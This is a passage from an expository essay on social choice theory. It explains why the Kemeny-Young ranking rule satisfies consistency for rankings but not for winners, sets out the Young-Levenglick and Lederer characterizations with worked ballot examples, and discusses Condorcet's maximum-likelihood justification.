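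Kemeny-Young returns abc and bac for the pair of ballots. For the cycle, it returns abc, bca and cab, which each score 1 because each follows two of the three majorities. Only abc appears in both results, so consistency for rankings requires abc alone for the five voters. Kemeny-Young does return abc alone, which puts the Condorcet winner first.

Given the cycle, Kemeny-Young rejects the rankings acb, bac and cba, so unlike the winner rule in the proof, it doesn't treat the cycle as a complete tie. The cycle is evidence for some rankings over others, although it favours no candidate.

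### Why the winners are not consistent

In the table of fifteen ballots, the best ranking is abc for group one and acb for group two, so a comes first in both. The best ranking for the merged group is cab, so c comes first. Kemeny-Young therefore violates consistency for winners. It doesn't violate consistency for rankings, because the two groups have no best ranking in common.

Ties play no part in this example. In each group and in the merged group, one ranking is best by at least two points.

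The table also shows why a loses even though each group's best ranking puts a first. The ranking abc is best in group one but ten points behind the best in group two, and acb is best in group two but eight points behind in group one. The ranking cab is best in neither group, but it is only four points behind in group one and two points behind in group two, which makes it the best overall.

The scores of rankings add up when groups merge, but if we score each candidate by the best ranking that puts them first, those scores don't always add up. Candidate a has 6 points in group one and 7 in group two, but only 5 in the merged group, because no single ranking gets both the 6 and the 7. Candidate c has 2 and 5, and 7 in the merged group, because the ranking cab gets both the 2 and the 5. Worst margins under minimax don't always add up either, for the same reason.

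A voter who put a first might reasonably complain about this result, since both groups ranked a above both rivals but the merged group ranked a below c. The complaint holds even if the voter cares about more than the winner, because the result also violates Smith's pair-by-pair version of the axiom.

A defender of Kemeny-Young can reply that six of the ten voters in group one preferred c to a. The ranking abc overrode that majority because it was the smallest in a cycle, and respecting the other two meant placing a above c. Group two prefers a to c by only three votes to two. Among all fifteen voters, c is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet method elects c. On this view, group one's ranking was a compromise, and its voters had no reason to defend it once more ballots arrived.

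### What this is worth when only the winner counts

Some decisions depend on the whole ranking. Lederer and colleagues give the example of a university hiring committee, which needs to know whom to approach next if its first choice declines the job. Such a committee would find it hard to justify a rule that could reverse an order on which two subcommittees fully agreed. Kemeny-Young never reverses such an order.

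In an election for mayor, by contrast, nobody acts on the order of the losers, so consistency for rankings guarantees much less than it seems to. When two groups elect the same winner, it guarantees that this candidate also wins the combined vote only if the groups agree on the complete order. If a model treats all candidates alike and draws the two groups independently, then, ignoring ties, groups ranking three candidates elect the same winner one time in three and return the same ranking one time in six. With ten candidates, they elect the same winner one time in ten and return the same ranking about once in 3.6 million. Real districts resemble each other more than that, but the axiom still applies less often as the number of candidates grows.

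Zwicker similarly notes that moving from winners to rankings substantially weakens the axiom. He also finds the ties troubling in a political setting. If six voters form a double majority cycle, the rule returns a tie among abc, bca and cab and excludes the other three rankings. He finds it hard to imagine how voters who had not studied voting theory would react to this result.

Kemeny-Young still gives winners some protection. If two groups return the same single ranking, its first candidate also wins the merged election. Copying every ballot the same number of times doesn't change the winners, since it multiplies every ranking's score by the same number. Zwicker points out that Dodgson's rule, another Condorcet method, lacks this second property. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.

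With three candidates, Kemeny-Young and minimax always elect the same winners. If there is a Condorcet winner, both rules elect that candidate. Otherwise, leaving aside ties, there is a cycle in which a beats b by p votes, b beats c by q, and c beats a by r. The three rankings that follow two of these majorities have the highest scores:

- abc scores p + q − r
- bca scores q + r − p
- cab scores r + p − q

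Each score is the sum of all three margins minus twice the margin that the ranking overrides, so the best ranking overrides the smallest margin. If the smallest is r, the best ranking is abc. Its top candidate, a, loses only once, by r votes, and is also the minimax winner because the other two candidates have larger defeats. In Condorcet's sixty-voter example, b loses only to a, by 6 votes, while a loses by 10 and c by 24, so both rules elect b. Brandt and colleagues confirm that the two rules also agree when there are ties.

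As a result, the earlier estimates of how often minimax violates consistency for winners also apply to Kemeny-Young when there are three candidates. A town electing only a mayor from three candidates gains no consistency by choosing Kemeny-Young over minimax. The two rules differ in how they rank the lower places. For ten identical abc ballots, minimax returns both abc and acb, while Kemeny-Young returns only abc, which scores 30 to acb's 10.

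With four candidates, minimax and Kemeny-Young can also elect different winners. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 6 votes, and all three beat d by 2. Minimax elects d because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though d loses to every other candidate. Kemeny-Young returns the rankings abcd, bcad and cabd, so a, b and c tie for first and d is last.

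## Why is Kemeny-Young the only such rule?

Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny-Young is the only ranking rule that is neutral, is consistent for rankings and satisfies their majority condition. Under this condition, the rule never returns a ranking that puts a candidate directly above one who beats them head to head, and if two adjacent candidates in a returned ranking are tied, the rule also returns the ranking with those two swapped. The theorem holds for any number of candidates and doesn't assume anonymity or continuity.

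Dropping any of the three conditions allows other rules. Without neutrality, a rule could add up margins as Kemeny-Young does but count the margin between a and b twice. It would still be consistent and follow majorities, but for the majority cycle abc + bca + cab it would return only abc and cab, because bca goes against the majority for a over b. Without consistency, one could use Slater's rule, which returns the rankings that go against the fewest majorities, regardless of the majorities' sizes. For Condorcet's sixty voters, Slater's rule returns abc, bca and cab, while Kemeny-Young returns only bca. Without the majority condition, one could rank the candidates by their Borda scores.

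### The weaker condition is not enough

Lederer points out that authors often misstate the theorem by replacing the majority condition with a weaker one that only requires the Condorcet winner to come first. The most prominent example is Zwicker's handbook chapter on voting theory. Under the weaker condition, Kemeny-Young is no longer the only such rule.

One counterexample breaks ties among the Kemeny-Young rankings by keeping those whose top candidate has the most first-choice votes. A Condorcet winner still comes first, since every Kemeny-Young ranking puts that candidate first. The rule is also consistent, because Conitzer and colleagues proved that any rule that adds up scores for whole rankings is consistent, even if it breaks ties with further scores. But for the two ballots abc and cba, Kemeny-Young returns all six rankings, and this rule drops the two that start with b.

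Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score and ranks the candidates in reverse order of elimination. It can differ from Kemeny-Young even when there are no ties. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because their Borda score is above average among the remaining candidates in every round. With the five ballots 3abc + 2cab, the Borda scores of a, b and c are 8, 3 and 4, so b is eliminated first. Then a beats c by three votes to two, and the ranking is acb. But three of the five voters prefer b to c, so Kemeny-Young returns abc.

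*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* lists Baldwin's rule as consistent for rankings, but this depends on how the rule handles ties, as Conitzer and colleagues found for instant-runoff voting. The rule can violate consistency if it returns every ranking that some way of breaking ties would produce. It is consistent if, when several candidates tie for elimination, it keeps only the choices that give the next eliminated candidate the lowest possible score, and handles any remaining ties the same way. With this tie-breaking, the rule compares whole rankings by a series of scores, so Conitzer and colleagues' result applies.

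### Only the margins matter

Young and Levenglick prove a stronger result than their main theorem by replacing the majority condition with a much weaker one, which they call quasi-Condorcet. If a candidate ties with every rival head to head, this condition requires that moving that candidate to any other position in a returned ranking give another returned ranking. In the profile abc + bca, for example, a ties with both rivals, and both voters prefer b to c. A rule that returns abc here must also return bac and bca. Borda's rule fails this condition because it gives b three points, a two and c one, and so returns only bac.

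Exactly three ranking rules are neutral, consistent and quasi-Condorcet:

- Kemeny-Young
- its reverse, which turns every Kemeny-Young ranking upside down
- the trivial rule, which always returns every ranking

With a single voter whose ballot is abc, Kemeny-Young returns abc, its reverse returns cba, and the trivial rule returns all six rankings. Only Kemeny-Young follows majorities, which proves the main theorem.

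The proof begins by showing that two groups with the same margins must have the same outcome. Call their profiles P and P′, and let Q be the profile that reverses every ballot in P. In P + Q every pair of candidates ties, so any candidate can move to any position, and the rule must return every ranking. Every pair also ties in P′ + Q, so the rule returns every ranking there too.

The merged group P + P′ + Q is P with the complete tie P′ + Q added, so it has the same outcome as P. It is also P′ with the complete tie P + Q added, so it has the same outcome as P′. P and P′ therefore have the same outcome. If P and P′ share voters, one can compare each of them with a third group that has the same margins and no voters in common with either.

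The rule must be anonymous, since margins do not record who cast which ballot. Using margins also makes the problem much smaller, because a profile with four candidates has 24 ballot counts but only six margins. As in Young's proof for scoring rules, copying ballots extends the rule to fractional margins.

### From one pair to a whole ballot

The next case is profiles in which only one margin is nonzero. In abc + cab, both voters prefer a to b, and c ties with a and with b. Candidate c can therefore go anywhere in the ranking, and only the order of a and b remains to be settled. The rule can return the rankings with a above b, the rankings with b above a, or all rankings. By neutrality, it must treat every other pair in the same way.

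Suppose that it follows the voters' preference. Then it returns the following rankings.

| Ballots | Only nonzero margin | Rankings returned |
|---|---|---|
| abc + cab | a over b | abc, acb, cab |
| acb + bac | a over c | abc, acb, bac |
| abc + bca | b over c | abc, bac, bca |

Only abc appears in all three rows, so by consistency the rule returns abc alone for the six ballots combined. In them, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by two votes. Two abc ballots have the same margins, so the rule also returns abc alone for them, and therefore for a single abc ballot.

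The same argument works for four candidates, using the four profiles in which one candidate ties with everyone and the margins among the other three match a single ballot. Repeating it extends the result to any number of candidates. If the rule follows the voters' preference on one pair, it returns a lone voter's ballot unchanged. If it reverses that preference, it reverses the lone voter's ballot, and reversing the rankings reduces this case to the first. If it returns both orders of the pair, it returns every ranking for every ballot, and so for every profile, which makes it the trivial rule. It remains to show that a rule that returns a lone voter's ballot unchanged must be Kemeny-Young.

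### Three candidates

With three candidates, the proof needs only five basic patterns of margins: the complete tie, the three patterns in the table above, and the majority cycle abc + bca + cab.

By neutrality, the rule must return either abc, bca and cab for the cycle, or acb, bac and cba, or all six. Adding one bac ballot rules out the last two possibilities. In the four ballots abc + bca + cab + bac, the only nonzero margin is b over c, so the rule returns abc, bac and bca. For the bac ballot alone, it returns only bac. If it also returned bac for the cycle, consistency would require it to return only bac for the four ballots, but it returns three rankings. The rule therefore returns abc, bca and cab for the cycle, as Kemeny-Young does.

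Whenever abc is a Kemeny-Young ranking, the margins are a sum of nonnegative multiples of these five patterns. The rule's outcome for each pattern includes abc, so by consistency its outcome for the sum is the overlap of the outcomes for the patterns used. Kemeny-Young is also consistent and gives the same outcome for each pattern, so the two rules agree on the sum. Renaming the candidates extends the argument to the other five rankings.

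In Condorcet's example of sixty voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10. These margins split into three parts.

| Part | Amount | Rankings returned |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 6 | abc, bca, cab |
| b over c alone | 18 | abc, bac, bca |
| c over a alone | 4 | bca, cab, cba |

Only the ranking bca appears in all three rows, so any neutral, consistent and quasi-Condorcet rule that copies a lone voter's ballot must return bca here.

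### Four candidates or more

With more candidates, there is no such short list of basic patterns, so Young and Levenglick use geometry, as Young had done for scoring rules. Each set of margins is a point in space. By consistency, the points where the rule returns a given ranking r form a convex region. There are finitely many of these regions and they fill the space, so at least one has an interior, and by neutrality they all do.

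The ranking r is the only outcome at every interior point of its region. Let X be an interior point, and let R be the point for a single ballot r. Moving a little way from X, directly away from R, leads to a point Y that is still in the region, so X lies between R and Y. The rule returns r alone at R, and r, perhaps with others, at Y, so by consistency it returns r alone at X. The interiors of two regions therefore cannot overlap, and a flat surface separates the two regions.

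The next step is to find the equation of this surface, which has one coefficient for each pair of candidates. Take the regions of abc and bca. Both rankings put b above c, so if b over c is the only nonzero margin, the rule returns both. That point must lie on the surface, which means that the coefficient for b and c is zero. The rule also returns both rankings for the majority cycle, where the margin of a over b is 1 and the margin of a over c is −1. That point lies on the surface too, so the coefficients for these two pairs are equal. The surface is therefore the set of points where

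(margin of a over b) + (margin of a over c) = 0,

and these are exactly the points where abc and bca have equal Kemeny-Young scores.

The same argument works for larger rankings. Suppose two rankings disagree about the pairs xy and xz but agree about yz. The cycle of x, y and z shows that the two disputed pairs have equal coefficients. If such links connect all the disputed pairs, Young and Levenglick call the rankings neighbours. For neighbours, the surface lies where their Kemeny-Young scores are equal. The rankings abc and bca are neighbours, but abc and cba are not, because they disagree about all three pairs, so none of the pairs are linked.

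So any ranking that the rule returns must score at least as high as each of its neighbours, and this means that no other ranking scores higher. One can picture the rankings as the corners of a flat-faced solid whose edges join neighbours. The Kemeny-Young score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so every corner without the highest score has at least one neighbour with a higher score.

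The rule therefore returns only Kemeny-Young rankings, but it might leave some out when several tie. Suppose it returned only one of two neighbours that tie for the best score. Young and Levenglick look only at the points where this tie occurs. Among these points, another surface would have to separate those where the rule returns one neighbour from those where it returns the other. By the same argument as before, the surface could separate them only by the difference between the neighbours' Kemeny-Young scores, which is zero at all of these points. No such surface can exist, so the rule must return both neighbours. The rankings that tie for the best score are the corners of a single face of the solid, and edges connect them all, so a rule that returns one of them must return every one.

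### Many ranking rules are consistent

Consistency for winners, together with anonymity, neutrality and continuity, leaves only the scoring rules. Consistency for rankings excludes much less, because every rule that adds up points for whole rankings satisfies it, however the points are set. The table shows how many points one abc ballot gives to each ranking under three such rules. For Borda, the table uses Conitzer and colleagues' method, which counts the first candidate's Borda points twice, the second candidate's once and the last candidate's not at all. For the mean, which minimises total squared distance, the points are 9 minus the squared distance.

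| Ranking | Kemeny-Young | Borda | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| acb | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| bac | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| bca | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| cab | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| cba | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Conitzer and colleagues conjectured that the neutral rules of this kind are exactly the neutral ranking rules that are consistent and continuous. Picking out a single rule then requires one more condition.

Lederer and colleagues single out the mean, which they call the Squared Kemeny rule, by replacing the majority condition with their proportionality condition for two rankings. When a ranking's proportional share of the disputed pairs is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, the rule must return the rankings for both numbers.

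A short calculation shows where the squares come from. Suppose a rule assigns a cost c(v, r) to returning r when a voter casts v, with no cost if r = v, and returns the rankings with the lowest total cost. Let r and r′ be rankings that differ on one pair, and let v be a ballot at distance d from r and d − 1 from r′. Out of 2d voters, one casts v and the other 2d − 1 cast r. Proportionality asks for a ranking half a swap away from r in the direction of v. Both r and r′ are equally close to this, so the rule must return both, and their total costs must be equal:

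c(v, r) = c(v, r′) + (2d − 1) × c(r, r′).

If the first swap away from the ballot has a penalty of 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so the total after d swaps is d². Lederer and colleagues also show that a single swap has the same penalty everywhere.

Their full theorem does not assume costs. Its proof cannot reduce profiles to margins, because the mean does not depend on margins alone. The profile with ballots abc and cba has the same margins as the profile with all six possible ballots, but the mean returns four rankings for the first and all six for the second. Lederer and colleagues do not know whether the theorem still holds without neutrality or continuity.

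### Removing the top or the bottom candidate

Kemeny-Young can also be singled out by what happens when a candidate drops out. Ideally, the order of two candidates would never depend on who else is running, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, the only ranking rules that satisfy this condition and respect unanimous preferences are dictatorships, which always copy the same voter's ballot. Young showed that a slightly weaker version of independence is enough to characterise Kemeny-Young.

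Local independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the order of the other candidates to stay the same if the first or the last candidate in the ranking drops out, but not if one in the middle does. For Condorcet's sixty voters, Kemeny-Young returns bca. If b drops out, c still comes before a, by 35 votes to 25. If a drops out, b still comes before c, by 42 votes to 18. But if c drops out, the order of a and b reverses, because 33 of the sixty voters prefer a to b.

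*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* separates the condition into its two halves and checks which rules satisfy each.

| Ranking rule | Order stays when the first candidate drops out | Order stays when the last candidate drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | yes | yes |
| Borda scores | no | no |
| Repeatedly rank the Borda winner next, then recount | yes | no |
| Baldwin's rule | no | yes |

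Baldwin's rule returned acb for 3abc + 2cab, but if a drops out, b beats c by three votes to two. For 3abc + 2bca, both Borda and the mean return bac, but if c drops out, a beats b by three votes to two.

Young proved in 1988 that Kemeny-Young is the only ranking rule that is anonymous, neutral, unanimous and consistent for rankings, and that satisfies local independence. Unanimous here means that if all voters cast the same ballot, the rule returns only that ranking. The result follows from Young and Levenglick's theorem. If x is directly above y in a returned ranking, we can remove the candidates above x one by one from the top, and those below y one by one from the bottom. By local independence, the rule must still put x above y when only those two are left.

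With two candidates, the rule must be majority rule. Suppose 33 voters prefer a to b and 27 prefer b to a. A group with 27 voters from each side is tied, so by symmetry the rule returns both orders for it. The other six voters all prefer a, so consistency gives ab for the full electorate. The rule therefore never puts a candidate directly above one who beats them head to head. If x is directly above y and the two tie, the rule also returns yx for that pair, and putting the other candidates back shows that it also returns the original ranking with x and y swapped. Together, these two properties are Young and Levenglick's majority condition.

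### Scoring pairs by their positions

Scoring rules give points to candidates according to their positions, while Kemeny-Young gives points to pairs of candidates regardless of their positions. Lederer combines the two in a family called bivariate scoring rules. Each ballot gives "x above y" points that depend on the positions of both x and y, and a ranking's total is the sum of the points for every pair in the order it ranks them. If every pair gets the same number of points wherever it appears, the rule is Kemeny-Young. If the points are the difference between two position scores, such as 3 − 1 = 2 for first place over third under Borda with four candidates, it is a scoring rule. The points can also be set in other ways, such as the cube of the number of places between the two candidates.

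In Lederer's main example, seven voters rank four candidates:

3abcd + 2bcda + 2cdab

If d turns out to be unavailable after the vote, Lederer's version of a scoring rule still uses the scores from the full ballots. Under Borda, c has 13 points, b has 12 and a has 11, so the remaining candidates rank cba. The rule that uses cubes also returns cba, while Kemeny-Young returns the exact opposite, abc. The scoring rules also respond differently from Kemeny-Young when another candidate becomes unavailable.

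| Available candidates | Borda, scored on full ballots | Kemeny-Young |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | cba | abc |
| a, b | ba | ab |
| b, c | cb | bc |
| a, c | ca | ca |

Borda satisfies what Lederer calls agenda consistency, which means that if a candidate becomes unavailable, the ranking of the others stays the same. Kemeny-Young does not satisfy this, because it ranks a above c when b is available and c above a when b is not. However, Kemeny-Young satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives, so its result depends only on how voters rank the available candidates. Borda violates this condition. If one deletes d from the seven ballots and recounts the Borda points, a gets 8, b gets 7 and c gets 6, so the ranking changes from cba to abc, even though no voter has changed their mind about a, b and c.

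All bivariate scoring rules satisfy a weaker condition, local agenda consistency. If every candidate drops out except a block who are next to one another in the ranking, the order of that block must still be one of the rule's results. Lederer proved that the bivariate scoring rules are exactly the ranking rules that satisfy this condition and are anonymous, neutral, continuous, faithful and consistent for rankings. Faithful here means that, with one voter and two available candidates, the rule never goes against the voter's preference and, for at least one ballot, follows it without a tie.

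Each of the two familiar kinds of rule then follows from one further condition. Strengthening local agenda consistency to full agenda consistency leaves only the scoring rules. To see why, take any three ballot positions and let three voters put a, b and c there in the three orders of the majority cycle. Unless the points for first over third equal the points for first over second plus those for second over third, the rule's pairwise results form a cycle. No ranking of all three candidates can match that cycle, so the points must add up this way, and each position then has its own score.

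Adding independence of infeasible alternatives instead leaves Kemeny-Young as the only rule. Suppose one voter ranks a first and b second, and another ranks b first and a second. Then a and b tie. If the first voter moves b to last place, neither voter's preference between a and b changes, so they must still tie. Ranking a first and b last therefore counts as much as ranking a first and b second, and the same argument applies to any other two pairs of positions. By Arrow's theorem, no bivariate scoring rule can satisfy both full agenda consistency and independence of infeasible alternatives.

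Lederer notes that Kemeny-Young is the only bivariate scoring rule that always puts a Condorcet winner first, so the weaker majority condition is enough within this family. The two earlier counterexamples are not bivariate scoring rules. Kemeny-Young with ties broken by first-choice votes is not continuous, and Baldwin's rule violates local agenda consistency. For 3abc + 2cab, Baldwin's rule puts c directly above b, but it ranks b above c when those are the only two candidates.

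## Why should consistency matter?

The reasons for wanting consistency matter most for Condorcet methods, which violate it when choosing winners. Brandt and colleagues list this violation as one of the two main criticisms of Condorcet's principle. One defence of the axiom appeals to fairness between groups of voters, and the other treats ballots as evidence about a correct answer.

### Districts that agree

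Suppose two districts each elect Ann, but the joint count elects someone else. Both districts have then lost, and neither can blame the other, because both chose Ann. Plurality and Borda never produce this result. Under a consistent rule, a candidate who wins one district can lose overall only if another district preferred someone else. Young and Levenglick treat it as common sense that committees which agree when they meet separately should still agree when they meet together.

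The axiom also limits the power of whoever decides how to group the voters. Take the fifteen ballots that refuted Copeland's rule and minimax, and suppose that they belong to two hiring panels:

- Panel one: 4abc + 3bca + 3cab
- Panel two: 3acb + 2cba

Under minimax, each panel picks a when the panels vote separately, but a joint meeting picks c. A dean can therefore choose between a and c by deciding whether to hold a joint meeting. Under a consistent rule, this decision makes no difference when the panels agree.

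Consistency gives fairly narrow protection against gerrymandering. Under a consistent rule, no map lets a losing candidate carry every district, but some map may still let them carry most. Simple majority rule is consistent, for example, but if three districts vote between a and b by 5 to 4, 5 to 4 and 0 to 9, a carries two of them and loses the joint count by 10 votes to 17. A plurality winner need not carry any district, so a hostile mapmaker could shut the overall winner out completely.

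A defender of Condorcet methods can go further and ask why agreement between districts should matter, since people, not districts, cast the votes. Eight of the fifteen panel members prefer c to a. If the dean appoints a because both panels chose a, those eight can complain that a majority wanted someone else. Their complaint holds however the voters are grouped, but the panels' agreement depends on the grouping. If, with the same ballots, one cab voter forms the first group and the other fourteen voters form the second, minimax elects c in the first and returns a tie between a and c in the second, so the only shared winner is now c.

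The fairness argument seems strongest where the groups matter in their own right, such as the member states of a federation or faculties with their own budgets. It is weaker for precincts that exist only to make counting easier. Courtin and colleagues answer the criticism differently, by asking how often violations of consistency occur.

### Condorcet's model of voting

The argument from evidence instead treats votes as judgments about which options are better. Condorcet assumed that some options really are better than others and that voters disagree because they make mistakes. Young illustrates this with Condorcet's sixty-voter example, but replaces the candidates with policies against crime. Policy a is hiring more police, b is longer prison sentences and c is training for former convicts. The voters are judging which policy reduces crime most per dollar, so there is a correct ranking even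 though nobody knows it.

Suppose 100 people choose between two options, with 55 voting for a and 45 for b, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. If a is better, the probability of this vote is some constant times 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵. If b is better, it is the same constant times 0.6⁴⁵ × 0.4⁵⁵. The vote is therefore (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if a is better. Statisticians call it maximum likelihood estimation to choose, as here, the hypothesis under which the observed data are most probable.

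For three or more candidates, Condorcet's model has a true ranking. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and gets each comparison right with probability p, which is above one half. All these judgments are independent, both between voters and between pairs. Let A(r) be the number of individual comparisons on the ballots that agree with a ranking r, and N the number of comparisons altogether. If r is the true ranking, A(r) of the judgments were right and N − A(r) were wrong, so the probability of the ballots is proportional to

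p^A(r) × (1 − p)^(N − A(r)) = (1 − p)^N × (p/(1 − p))^A(r).

The factor (1 − p)^N is the same for every ranking, so each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by p/(1 − p), which is more than 1 because p is above one half. The most likely ranking is therefore the one with the most agreements, which is the Kemeny-Young ranking, and we don't need to know p to find it. For the sixty voters, bca has 104 agreements and abc has 100, so if p is 0.6, the ballots are about five times (1.5⁴) as likely under bca as under abc.

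A voter who judges each pair separately may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, a cycle that no ballot can express. With three candidates this happens with probability p(1 − p), or 24% of the time when p is 0.6. If a voter who produces a cycle starts again, the probability of every possible ballot rises by the same factor, whichever ranking is true, so the comparison between rankings doesn't change. Conitzer and Sandholm also note that the cycles are harmless to the method. However, a voter who has to avoid cycles no longer judges the pairs independently, which makes the model a little less tidy.

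Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates. Two centuries later, Young solved the general case and recognised the solution as the rule Kemeny had proposed for other reasons.

### Why estimates are consistent

Consistency follows from the independence of the votes. Let V₁ and V₂ be the ballots of two groups, and suppose that r is a most likely ranking for each group taken alone. Because the votes are independent once we fix the true ranking, the probability of all the ballots is the product

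P(V₁ + V₂ | r) = P(V₁ | r) × P(V₂ | r).

The reasoning that worked for sums of scores works for products too, so the full axiom follows, ties included.

The argument does not depend on pairs or on p. It works for any noise model, meaning any specification of how probable each ballot is for each possible truth, provided that the votes are independent and all voters follow the same probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm state the result as a lemma. It implies that if a rule gives two groups the same outcome and their union a different one, then no such noise model makes that rule a maximum likelihood estimate. Their counterexamples for Copeland and minimax therefore show both that these rules fail to respect districts and that neither is a maximum likelihood estimate under any such model.

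The lemma applies separately to winners and to rankings, and the answers differ.

| Rule | Can estimate the best candidate | Can estimate the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | yes | yes |
| Kemeny-Young | no | yes |
| Instant-runoff voting | no | yes, with a limit on the number of voters |
| Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs | no | no |

To prove that a voting rule picks the candidate most likely to be best, one has to produce a noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm's model for scoring rules assumes that if w is the best candidate, a ballot that gives w s points has a probability proportional to 2ˢ. Multiplying over all the ballots gives 2 to the power of w's total score, so the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be best. They think that rules that have such a model are in a sense more natural, at least when the main purpose of a vote is to pool information. They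 also see a practical use for the model, since people can ask whether they believe it and change the rule if they don't.

Conitzer and colleagues later showed that a neutral ranking rule is a maximum likelihood estimate if and only if it adds up points for whole rankings. The proof uses logarithms to turn a noise model's probabilities into points, so that products become sums. In the other direction, it raises 2 to the power of the points and scales the results to add up to 1. Neutrality ensures that the scaling is the same for every true ranking. The equivalence fails without neutrality. For example, a rule that always returns abc trivially adds up points, but it is not a maximum likelihood estimate under any noise model, because if some ballots are more likely when abc is true, others must be less likely.

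Instant-runoff voting is a borderline case. Its noise model must make some probabilities so much smaller than others that a single vote in an earlier round outweighs any number of votes in later rounds. Any fixed set of probabilities fails once there are enough voters, and Conitzer and colleagues proved that no single model works for every number of voters.

*Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) extended the theory to any kind of ballot and outcome. Using Myerson's theorem, Pivato showed that an anonymous and neutral rule with finitely many ballots and outcomes is a maximum likelihood estimate if and only if it is consistent and continuous. So for electing a winner from ranked ballots, the consistent rules are nearly the same as the rules that could be estimates from independent evidence.

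Pivato's result covers rankings less completely, because his version of neutrality requires the rule to treat all outcomes as interchangeable. With three candidates, there are 720 ways to shuffle the six rankings, and only six of them come from renaming candidates. Kemeny-Young is not neutral in this sense, since it treats abc as closer to acb than to cba. The direct calculation still shows that it is a maximum likelihood estimate. Pivato combines this with Young's 1988 theorem to give another characterization of Kemeny-Young, as the only ranking rule that is anonymous, neutral between candidates and a maximum likelihood estimate, and that respects unanimous ballots and satisfies local independence.

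The argument from evidence therefore supports consistency for rankings in general, but it supports Kemeny-Young only under Condorcet's model. Borda also has a noise model, and so does the mean, which minimises total squared distance. In Condorcet's model, each further step between a ballot and the truth divides the ballot's probability by the same amount. A model that fits the mean might divide it by 2 for the first step, 8 for the second and 32 for the third, making badly mistaken ballots extremely rare. Which model describes real voters is an empirical question. Pivato warns that a model isn't plausible just because it fits a rule.

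### The best ranking and the best candidate

Someone who fully accepts Condorcet's model may still not want to use Kemeny-Young to choose a single winner. The candidate at the top of the most likely ranking may not be the one most likely to be best, because another candidate can come first in several fairly likely rankings.

The fifteen ballots show this. The six rankings have the following numbers of agreements out of 45.

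| Ranking | Agreements |
|---|---|
| cab | 26 |
| acb | 25 |
| abc | 24 |
| cba | 21 |
| bca | 20 |
| bac | 19 |

If all six rankings were equally probable before the vote, the probability that each is true, given the ballots, is proportional to p/(1 − p) raised to its number of agreements. The probability that a is the best candidate is the sum of the probabilities of abc and acb. For c, it is the sum of the probabilities of cab and cba.

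| Judgments correct | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 46.5% | 6.1% | 47.4% |
| p = 0.55 | 43.8% | 16.0% | 40.2% |

The most likely ranking is cab in both cases. But when voters are right only 55% of the time, the candidate most likely to be best is a. The switch between a and c happens when p is about 0.594. Below that value, the rankings are close enough in probability that a's second and third places in the list outweigh c's first and fourth.

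Candidate a is also the Borda winner, with 17 points to 16 for c and 12 for b, which is not a coincidence. If p is only slightly above one half, p/(1 − p) is 1 + e for a tiny e, and raising it to the power k gives roughly 1 + ke. Comparing the total likelihoods of the rankings that put each candidate first then amounts to comparing their total agreements. These are 49 for a, 47 for c and 39 for b, and each is twice the candidate's Borda score plus 15. The 15 is the same for every candidate because the two rankings that put a candidate first order the other two in opposite ways, so each voter agrees with exactly one of them on that pair. The same cancelling happens with any number of candidates, so the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best whenever voters do only a little better than guessing.

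Young pointed out in 1988 that Borda's rule can for this reason be the better way to estimate the single best candidate. Pivato describes a simpler model, also due to Young, in which each voter has probability p of correctly judging the best candidate to be better than any given rival, but tosses a fair coin when comparing two of the others. The ballots then carry information only about which candidate is best, and the Borda winner is the most likely to be best whenever p is above one half. According to Pivato, Young suspected that Condorcet knew or guessed that Borda's rule had a justification of this kind, and left it out to snub his rival.

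### Agreeing for different reasons

One objection to requiring consistency for winners holds even if every assumption of Condorcet's model is true. Two groups can agree on a candidate for different reasons, and their merged ballots then contain information that is missing from both groups' results.

The two panels do this. Here is the probability that each candidate is best, given the ballots in each panel and in both combined, with p = 0.6.

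| Ballots | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel one | 50.5% | 27.1% | 22.4% |
| Panel two | 47.4% | 6.1% | 46.5% |
| Both panels | 46.5% | 6.1% | 47.4% |

Someone who sees only panel one's ballots should bet on a, as should someone who sees only panel two's, but someone who sees both sets should bet on c. None of them has made a mistake, and the votes are independent in the way Condorcet assumed. The same reversal occurs for every p above 0.594.

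This happens because, as the Kemeny-Young scores of these ballots showed, each panel reaches *a* through a ranking that the other panel's ballots count against. The ranking *abc* has a probability of 42% in panel one but only 6% in panel two, while *cab* has 19% and 28%.

This doesn't contradict Conitzer and Sandholm's lemma. In Condorcet's model the votes are independent once we fix the whole ranking, but not if we fix only the best candidate. If all we know is that a is best, the first abc ballot makes it more likely that b is truly better than c, and so more likely that later voters will rank b above c. The lemma for winners needs a model like Young's simpler one for Borda, where the best candidate alone determines the probability of each vote. Consistency for winners is therefore a reasonable demand on an estimate only if the order of the other candidates carries no information, which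 isn't true in Condorcet's model.

Conitzer and Sandholm compare violations of the axiom to a well-known paradox in medical statistics, in which a treatment looks helpful in each of two groups of patients but harmful when researchers pool the data. Which result to trust depends on the case. With patients, the separate results are often more trustworthy, for instance when sicker patients were more likely to get the treatment. In the panel example, the pooled result is more trustworthy because the model gives every voter the same accuracy and the pooled ballots contain everything the separate ones do.

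A supporter of consistency for winners can reply in two ways. One is to appeal to fairness, since people in both panels can see that a won twice, and an explanation about multiplied probabilities may not persuade them. The other is to ask each panel for a complete ranking instead of just a winner. The disagreement between abc and acb is then visible from the start, and nobody assumes that a will win overall. Consistency for rankings never requires an outcome that conflicts with Condorcet's model.

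### Voters who influence one another

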